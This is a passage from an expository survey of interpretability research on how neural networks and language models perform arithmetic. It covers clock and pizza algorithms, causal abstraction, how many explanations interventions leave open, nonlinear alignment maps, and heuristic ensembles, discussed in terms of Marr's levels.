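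They tested this on hundreds of networks with n = 59, and on the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. In both released networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc. Only an MLP that receives the two inputs side by side formed a torus. Since a disc is a flattened torus, they conclude that all these networks compute the same map, from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes.

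Their own measurements do not entirely rule out the other view. They compared networks with constant attention to networks with learned attention, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The statistic was under 0.04 for the inputs that activate each neuron most, a difference they call subtle. It was about 0.78 for gradient symmetry, a difference they call very strong in their table, although gradient symmetry did not always separate the two groups. They also report that some neurons in networks with learned attention receive a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. Networks with learned attention thus seem to start much like the pizza algorithm but use attention for part of the clock algorithm's multiplication.

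An intervention can distinguish the clock from the pizza. Suppose we double the length of the vector for 10 before the network adds it to 3. A pure clock still answers 1, because this doubles the product without changing its direction. In a pure pizza, the longer vector pulls the midpoint toward 10, to (0.5, −0.37). That point is at about −36 degrees, and doubling the angle gives −72 degrees, which is closest to the position of 10, so the answer changes from 1 to 10. Anyone who can make this intervention therefore has to treat the two as different algorithms.

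Other interventions do not separate them. Imagine a network for the 12-hour clock with two circles, of frequencies 1 and 5. We run it on 10 + 3, but take the second circle's contribution to the scores from a run on 5 + 4. The score for c is then

cos 30°(1 − c) + cos 150°(9 − c)

This is highest for c = 2, which is neither the base's answer, 1, nor the source's, 9. The pizza also gives 2, because its extra factor is 0.26 for both contributions. For other pairs, the factors can be unequal and may change the answer. But a causal model whose only intermediate variables are the sums as each circle represents them describes both networks, exactly for the clock and approximately for the pizza.

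The two views are compatible once we say which variables each one allows. The clock and the pizza are different algorithms if there are variables for the two separate points, but two implementations of one algorithm if there are variables only for each frequency's result. Blass and colleagues raised the same problem of grain about Euclid's method. The disagreement is also partly about the word *algorithm*. Earlier studies used it for what a network does at a single frequency, while the paper on approximate cosets uses it for the whole network's strategy.

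The choice of translation also matters. Networks trained to multiply mod p had seemed to use many frequencies and no clear algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed this way because researchers had described them with the waves that suit addition. Mod 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents, and get 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7. If we relabel each number by its exponent, we see that the network uses only a few frequencies and adds exponents on a circle. One algorithm can therefore compute two different functions, depending on how we encode the inputs and outputs.

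### Which of Marr's levels

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares its abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points and can be implemented with different data structures. This comparison suits the algorithmic level better than the computational level, where the paper places the algorithm. A table of all the sums would compute the same function without any frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer did something similar early in training, when it had memorized its training pairs but did not yet use its five frequencies.

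The proposal includes a kind of "why", since the theorem explains why the method works with only a few frequencies, but it doesn't explain why the function suits the task. The abstract algorithm belongs at a coarse-grained algorithmic level, or at Peacocke's level 1.5, because it specifies what information about a + b the network uses but not the steps that produce it. The clock and the pizza specify more of those steps, and the account of how ReLU neurons approximate an integral specifies still more.

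## Whether interventions single out one algorithm

The teams that studied modular addition each tested only the algorithms they had thought of, so none could tell how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. They found that many explanations of what a network does nearly always meet the usual criteria.

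### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, the reverse of XNOR. Then they searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search tested every possible circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) by itself, and 85 of them gave all the right answers. It then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of those 85 as logic gates, by choosing a threshold above which a neuron's activation counts as 1. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

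The second search started with candidate algorithms. For each one, it tried every group of neurons as a possible site for each variable and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms tested on this network reached 100% IIA. In all, the search found 159 perfect matches, excluding any that a broader match already covered.

Some of the 45,543 explanations may be rough versions of the same better one, as a neuron in another of the paper's networks suggests. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. With a threshold of −0.003, the neuron looks like a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it looks like a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. A variable with three values would describe the neuron better than either gate, but the search allowed only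 two values.

Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. One circuit in that network has 24 readings, and the first two disagree only about the output neuron, which takes input from gates P and Q. One reading has the neuron compute "not P" and the other "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. An intervention could set both to 0, but the first search for readings used only runs without interventions, so it reveals little about which readings interventions can distinguish.

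The second search is more relevant because it used interventions. For the network with the 24 readings, Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 ways to write XOR as a formula of limited depth with AND, OR and NOT. Interventions eliminated 52 of them, while behavior could not have eliminated any, since all 56 give the same outputs. But the other four had perfect matches, so interventions did not single out one algorithm. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because its four inputs give only 16 combinations of base and source.

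Many of the 159 matches place the same algorithm in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations because they describe different causal paths through the network. But a network can hold the same variable in two places, for example in one layer and again in the next, so finding it twice doesn't make either finding wrong. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that an exact transformation doesn't determine where in the network each variable of the algorithm is.

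The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The table gives the median among networks that had at least one.

| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting with algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a group of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons to spare for each. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which by this trend would reduce the number of explanations, but they are also enormous, which would increase it.

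Méloux and colleagues could not search a large network exhaustively, but they trained a bigger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, though they compare circuits rather than algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Different inputs led to different circuits, but the circuits were interchangeable in function. They may well carry out one algorithm with different parts, which Marr would have expected. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is more worrying, because the explanation depends on the analyst. *Are Causal Neuron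 Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an early version of the problem of too many explanations. They argued that, on a naive theory of implementation, almost any object runs almost any program. The theory requires only a map from the object's states to the program's states under which the object goes through them in the right order. Suppose a program alternates between two states, and a rock cools through four temperatures in four minutes. If we map the first and third temperatures to one state and the second and fourth to the other, the rock counts as running the program, and under another map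 it counts as running a different one.

The map covers only what the rock actually did, not what would have happened if the program had started in its other state or received another input. Chalmers replied by requiring more structure. In his combinatorial state automata, a state is a list of components, much like the seven variables of the XNOR circuit. To implement one, a physical system must have a part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A cooling rock has no part that corresponds to B₂ and would change the answer if it were changed.

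According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers presumed that causal requirements like these would defeat the triviality argument. Abstraction-under-translation includes such requirements, since the result must be right after every matched intervention. But it also lets us first redescribe the network in new variables, which is enough to bring the problem back.

### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every reversible translation of a layer is permitted, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including ones that copy values from runs with interventions of their own. It rests on five assumptions:

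1. The possible inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts but not of lists of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that output, without a tie.
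4. The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The hierarchical equality task illustrates the proof. Suppose a network has a hidden layer that distinguishes all sixteen inputs. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their digits in binary, so (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3. We then translate the layer so that two of its new variables, U and V, both equal n on input number n. U stands for whatever intermediate variable the algorithm has.

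If we copy U from source 3 into base 14, we get U = 3 and V = 14. No input produces this combination, so nothing yet determines which activations it translates back into, and we can choose them to suit the algorithm:

- In the XNOR circuit, copying B₁ makes the first pair count as the same, while the second pair still differs. The answer should be no, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network output no.
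- In the algorithm that stores only the first object, the copying turns the base into (0, 1, 1, 0), in which both pairs differ. The answer should be yes, so we choose activations that produce a yes.

There are 240 such mixed combinations. The same network implements the XNOR circuit if we fill in all 240 choices one way, and the other algorithm if we fill them in the other way. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Because activations are real numbers, there are always enough to give each combination its own. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

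The network contributes only enough information to identify the input and the ability to output both answers. We supplied the algorithm when we wrote the list of 240 choices.

This result does not apply to the hand-built network with thirteen neurons, because its first hidden layer loses information. All four neurons in that layer are 0 on both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so copying from either source must have the same effect. But with (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base, the algorithm that stores the first object requires a yes after copying from the first source and a no after copying from the second. No translation of the layer can produce both outputs, so interventions rule out this algorithm for that layer.

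Language models may not discard enough information to violate the second assumption, that different inputs produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies this assumption, if we ignore rounding. In a network they had trained on hierarchical equality, no two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked produced the same activations.

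### Experiments with flexible maps

The theorem proves that a suitable translation exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

The first test of the flexible map used a network trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the XNOR circuit fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the comparisons were available. With the flexible map, this pattern disappeared because the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also reached an IIA of more than 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

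The flexible map did not fit the algorithm that stores the first object, however. Its IIA stayed at about 50%. When the team trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fit more than 99% of them, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it never fit more than 55% of them. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity. In practice, a flexible map can still fit one algorithm better than another, but we expect the difference to be smaller with a larger map.

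The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the person who receives the drink in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the flexible map reached a perfect or nearly perfect IIA in models of all four sizes before any training. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. With a rotation as the map, IIA rose with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

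Several of these experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The random networks and the two smallest trained Pythia models violate the fifth because they don't solve their tasks. The hierarchical equality experiments violate the first because their inputs were lists of real numbers. These results are therefore separate evidence that a flexible map can supply an algorithm the network doesn't have, rather than confirmation of the proof. A network that fails at a task can still get a high IIA because the test hardly ever uses the same input as both base and source. When the two inputs are the same, the translation cancels out and the network gives its usual wrong answer.

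In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to keep the variables of one algorithm in particular neurons and trained others to do the same for a second algorithm. Both algorithms solve the same task, which has three pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs also matches. And-Or-And checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then answers yes if either result is true. And-Or checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then answers yes if both results are true.

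| Algorithm built in by training | IIA of And-Or-And, rotation | IIA of And-Or, rotation | Both algorithms, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | nearly perfect |
| And-Or | about 65% | about 100% | perfect |

Interventions using rotations identified the correct algorithm in both cases. Those using the flexible map could not distinguish between the candidate algorithms, even though the training was designed to produce one of them.

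### A circuit that finds the answer early

A doubtful match can arise even with a small network and a simple translation. Geiger and colleagues describe an alternative circuit for hierarchical equality in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ already holds the final answer, and C copies D₂. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ and C are 0. D₁ affects nothing, so C stays 0 if we hold D₁ at 0. Without a translation, this circuit would fail the interchange test for B₁.

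The translation keeps D₁ as B₁ and replaces D₂ with B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂), which is 0 here. Suppose we set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ at 0. When we translate back, D₂ must be 1, because XNOR(0, D₂) is 0 only when D₂ is 1. So D₂ changes from 0 to 1, C copies D₂, and the answer becomes yes, as in the XNOR circuit.

The answer changed only because the translation changed D₂, which contained the finished answer. D₁ still had no effect of its own. It therefore seems wrong to say that the circuit works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. Geiger and colleagues understand this intuition, but they think it is about what makes a good explanation.

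### The interpretability illusion

A rotation can also make an idle variable affect the model's behavior. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem for DAS in 2023, calling it an interpretability illusion. They showed that changing a subspace can change a model's behavior by activating a normally dormant pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to illustrate this. The input x is either −1 or 1, and the output O should equal x:

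P = x  Q = 0  R = x  O = 2Q + R

Without intervention, the output depends only on R. P encodes x but doesn't affect the output, and Q would affect the output but is always 0. If we copy P and Q from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = −1, the output stays at −1, because Q is 0 in both. If we instead copy only the component along the diagonal between the P and Q axes, we add 1 to each neuron, so P becomes 0 and Q becomes 1. R is still −1, so O = 2 − 1 = 1, which is the source's answer. Swapping the source and base also produces the source's answer, so the IIA is 100% at a site that normally contributes nothing to the output.

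Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had worked on DAS, replied in 2024. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply is that the illusions may be artifacts of particular ways of evaluating DAS, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues emphasize its further point that an explanation from DAS still lets researchers predict and control the model.

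Both sides are partly right about the three-neuron example. Copying the diagonal part controls the output perfectly, and the match satisfies the definition of abstraction-under-translation. But the network does not normally get its answer from P and Q. We could have discovered this by copying both neurons whole, which has no effect. The illusion is also about where the network carries x, not which algorithm it uses, because the network does pass x to the output. The circuit that finds the answer early is a harder case because the translation changes which algorithm the network appears to use.

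*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can produce false variables as well as false locations. It defines parasite features as those that link causally unrelated parts of a network so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone sometimes failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks. Adding another linear map made the search more powerful, but it also made spurious pathways like the one from gender to verb number more likely.

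### Restricting the translations

Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma. If we permit only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but if we also permit nonlinear maps, even a perfect match may not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Linear maps are a good place to start because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the one before, so it can easily use a quantity that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea that networks encode quantities this way to Paul Smolensky's work in the 1980s, and list successful studies of arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and factual recall that assume it. They knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a large pretrained language model, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have one. These networks store a symbol as a direction and its position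 in the sequence as the length of the vector along that direction, so symbols at different positions lie at different distances from the origin, like the layers of an onion.

The restriction excludes some of the doubtful matches. The translation of the circuit that finds the answer early is not linear, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ plus a constant is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. The table of 240 choices would not generally be linear either. But more than one algorithm still remains. The left-first and right-first programs for adding three numbers can be translated into each other using only addition and subtraction. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms in one XOR network by grouping neurons, without any translation.

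Another proposal is to permit any map but penalize complicated ones. This has some appeal because a rotation of the two-neuron network for hierarchical equality is much simpler to specify than 240 separate choices. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps also became sufficient as training went on. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer, so a map can't turn a tiny difference between activations into a large one.

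It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Suppose a rotation gives one algorithm an IIA of 90%, while a slightly curved map gives another 97%. The theory of causal abstraction does not determine which to prefer. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be. They suggested comparing probes with controls, measuring their complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe them, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

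The choice of alignment map affects how to interpret the weak results on the carry in two-digit addition. If a more flexible map raised the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the network might represent the carry in a form that rotations miss, or the map might be computing part of the carry itself.

### Testing on new inputs

A third reply is that a real match should hold for inputs the search never used. The list of 240 choices fails this test because it covers only sixteen inputs, and adding a seventeenth would require new entries. Sutter and colleagues themselves compare their proof to an extreme form of overfitting, and point out that it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

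One of their experiments supports this reply. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used to train the map. When the team tested with entirely different names, the flexible map failed on the largest model with random weights. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and a rotation did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which testing with new sentences alone did not do.

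Geiger and colleagues give generalization an even larger role. They cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear translations to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped them predict how the models would behave on new versions of a task. A new version of the price-range task, for example, might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to answer correctly when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already had.

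This reply is the most convincing because it requires what we wanted from an explanation in the first place, but it has two limits. The test with new names compared a trained model with a random one, not two algorithms in the same trained model, and nobody has shown that it would separate And-Or-And from And-Or when the map is flexible. It also wouldn't rule out the circuit that finds the answer early. Given arrows coded as 0 and 1, that circuit will still answer correctly, and the translation into the XNOR algorithm will still hold.

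### Settling for less from implementation

A fourth reply, from Geiger and colleagues, is to accept the theorem. Anyone who finds the right translation can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, one variable at a time. The researchers find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer for a single behavior of one network at one moment. On this view, the proof describes a way to gain control of the network, though it is rarely practical to follow.

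But they add that we almost always want more than this. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will change with further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, so we can't list all their inputs in advance. The definition of implementation alone doesn't guarantee help with any of these problems. This reply therefore defends the definition by giving up the hope that interventions will identify the one algorithm that explains a network's behavior when there is no limit on the translations.

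Méloux and colleagues consider a similar retreat, in which researchers would judge explanations by their usefulness and stop expecting only one to be right. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results for every experiment. Physicists use whichever is convenient.

The comparison works only for explanations that predict the same result for every experiment. The XNOR circuit and the circuit that computes the answer early give the same output for every input, and they also match under interventions if we translate the interventions. But they differ when a single part breaks. A fault that reverses B₁ makes every output of the XNOR circuit wrong, while the other circuit still gives correct outputs if the same fault reverses D₁, because nothing in it depends on D₁.

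## Heuristic ensembles and the existence of an algorithmic level

The disputes so far have been about which algorithm a network implements. But a language model might not implement any algorithm, or at least not one a person would recognize. It could do arithmetic correctly by adding up the effects of thousands of crude rules, each of which determines only one fact about the answer, such as that it lies between 150 and 180.

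### Thousands of rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for rules of this kind in four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B). They used problems of the form "226 − 68 =", with whole numbers from 0 to 300, each of which is a single token in these models. Most of their results are for Llama3-8B, which solves 95% of such problems.

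They first used activation patching to find a circuit. They copied the output of one component at a time from a run on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted toward that problem's answer. Only six attention heads mattered for addition, subtraction and division, and only twenty for multiplication. Three of these heads copy the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer.

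To check the circuit, the team replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything averaged) ÷ (score with the whole model − score with everything averaged)

This measure divides the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. The circuit's average of 0.96 doesn't mean that it solves 96% of the problems, because the ratio can be close to 1 even when a wrong answer scores highest.

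The circuit is still large because it includes every MLP layer. But about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough, or about 3,200 per operation. Roughly 45% of these neurons were specific to one operation.

A neuron in an MLP layer responds to some pattern in its input, then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its response. If that vector raises the scores of certain numbers, the neuron works like a rule that favors those answers whenever the pattern occurs. Other neurons respond to only one of the two operands and seem to supply information to later layers.

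We can follow "226 − 68 =" through several of these neurons. In the first layer, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads in layers 15 and 16 copy the vectors of the two numbers to the equals sign. In layer 24, a neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Other neurons should stay inactive, such as one that responds to pairs of equal numbers and raises the score of 0, and one that responds to results that are multiples of 8.

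A few rules together can pick out 158, though no single rule can. The first rule in this table is the one from layer 24. The other two are invented examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

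To classify a neuron, the team compared the problems that fit a rule with an equal number of problems that activated the neuron most. They counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. The threshold is easier to meet for broader rules. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%.

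The stronger evidence comes from switching neurons off. Switching off the neurons that matched a given rule reduced accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In a second test, the team used only the numbers in a problem to work out which rules should apply, then switched off neurons that matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

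Llama3-8B had more matching neurons, on average, for 50 problems it got wrong than for 50 it solved, so its errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

The rules also seem to be the main method from early in training. The final set built up gradually across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. At each stage, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which is evidence that the rules did not replace an earlier method.

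Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Waves and parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a much tidier method for some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a mainly by nine quantities:

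a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle with T positions. The circle for T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Adding the linear term a stretches each circle into a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses these nine quantities, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations there with those the quantities predict for a. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer a + b by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activations for a.

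Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add by the clock method known from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. But they could not isolate the multiplication that the clock requires, and they acknowledge that the clock might be only one of several methods the models use.

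Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLP neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and followed the effects of one feature on another. They found two parallel paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works with last digits, where a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

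Neither path carries a 1. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the 1 is carried. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of its algorithm. The tracing is also limited, since it takes the attention patterns as given and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

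### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Suppose a neuron's response to a result s follows the wave cos(2π(s − 8)/10). The response peaks when s ends in 8, so we could describe the neuron as following either a rule about last digits or a wave with period 10. Likewise, cos(2π(s − 165)/100) is above 0.59 only when s is between 150 and 180, or in that range shifted by a multiple of 100. A neuron that combined this wave with a rough measure of size would behave like the rule in layer 24. In Claude, the last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and the approximate path has the same function as the largest circle and the straight line.

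*Arithmetic in the Wild* connects the neurons with the waves more directly. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "Which month is six months after August?" Just before the MLP in layer 18, distributed alignment search (DAS) could isolate the month and the number to add, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, and the answer became available.

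At this point the answer is still an ordinary number, 14. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations the other way, from months questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, the sum was right in 63% of interventions, so many of its mistakes came later, in turning the sum into a month.

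In this layer, 28 neurons (0.2%) perform most of the addition. They fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group together places the sum on a circle with its period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses the example 6 + 8, where the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give 0, 4 and 4. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

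One of these neurons responds to questions about hours when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, it looks like another heuristic. Its place in a larger scheme becomes clear only when we add its output to that of the others in its group. Goodfire calls the account incomplete because the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving the sum around them.

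The accounts differ on whether the model has an intermediate sum. If the rules promote answers directly, the model doesn't need one, but the February experiment shows that Llama-3.1-8B has one. Some of the late rules that Nikankin and colleagues found may therefore use a result that earlier layers have already computed. Their probes are consistent with this, because they can decode the answer at the equals sign from about layer 16, well before the range rule in layer 24. But that rule is for subtraction in a slightly earlier version of the model, so it may work differently.

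The conflict is harder to resolve for other operations. On integer division by 5, Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine quantities recovered less of the effect of the real activations than an equally long summary built without assuming waves (4.55 against 5.24), and the same was true on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65). GPT-J must therefore use something about numbers that the helix leaves out, and a collection of rules remains the more complete description of these operations.

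### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and the Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Some studies published in 2026 use models from 2025, but these are still fairly small and answer without first reasoning in writing.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it needs the sum of the current column and the carry from the columns that it has not yet written. They propose that its activations contain a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

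Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

If the model only estimates Φ, with some random error, it should make mistakes mostly when Φ is close to a whole number. For example, if it estimated a potential of 1.98 as 2.01, it would carry 2 instead of 1 and produce a digit that is one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors did follow this pattern. In their account, the model does something like school addition, except that the carry is estimated imprecisely, rather than applying a loose collection of rules. Their evidence comes mainly from probes and maps of the last layer's activations, which are weaker evidence about causes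 than an interchange intervention would be.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. Using logarithms to base 10, the correct rule is that the first quantity is larger if

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

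is positive, which it isn't. The models did well when this total was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

The paper's interventions acted on the two differences in brackets. Adding these differences always gives the right answer, so the interventions are evidence that the models group the computation this way, but not that they use crude rules. The evidence for crude rules comes from predicting the models' preferences. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths close to the boundary, a formula that used only the signs of the two differences (which number is larger, and which unit is larger) explained 76% of the variance, while one that used their exact sizes explained 6%. The other models and sets of units showed the same general trend. The models seem to have the sizes available, at least approximately, but to rely heavily on the signs. The formulas were linear, though, and could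 have missed more complicated rules.

### The argument that there is no algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues don't discuss Marr's levels, but their title suggests an argument that we can spell out:

1. An algorithm is compact, meaning that its description is much shorter than a list of its answers.
2. An algorithm is ordered, with steps that follow one another.
3. An algorithm is general, so that it works on new inputs of the same kind.
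4. A heuristic ensemble is not compact, ordered or general.
5. A model that relies on one therefore has no algorithm, and Marr's algorithmic level has nothing to describe.

The first premise is too strong, because an algorithm need not be compact. A cash register that looks up its sums in a stored table has an algorithm, even though the table is about as far from compact as possible. How compact the ensemble is also remains unclear. Only 3,200 neurons handle the 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, but a full specification must list how strongly each neuron promotes each of its answers, so it could be longer than the table. A better description can shorten the specification. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, six periods summarize much of what 28 separate rules do.

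Marr counted parallel methods as algorithms, so an algorithm's steps need not run in order. The ensemble of arithmetic heuristics still has some order, because the first layer marks features of each number, attention heads bring the numbers together, and later neurons use what earlier ones supply. Outside arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues found sequential and parallel computation in a single answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also used a shortcut in parallel. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

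The premise about generality is the most plausible, because we expect someone who has learned to add to be able to add larger numbers too, and a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the thousands. But a cash register also has a largest number it can handle, and a program that gives a wrong answer because a number exceeds its storage limit is still following an algorithm.

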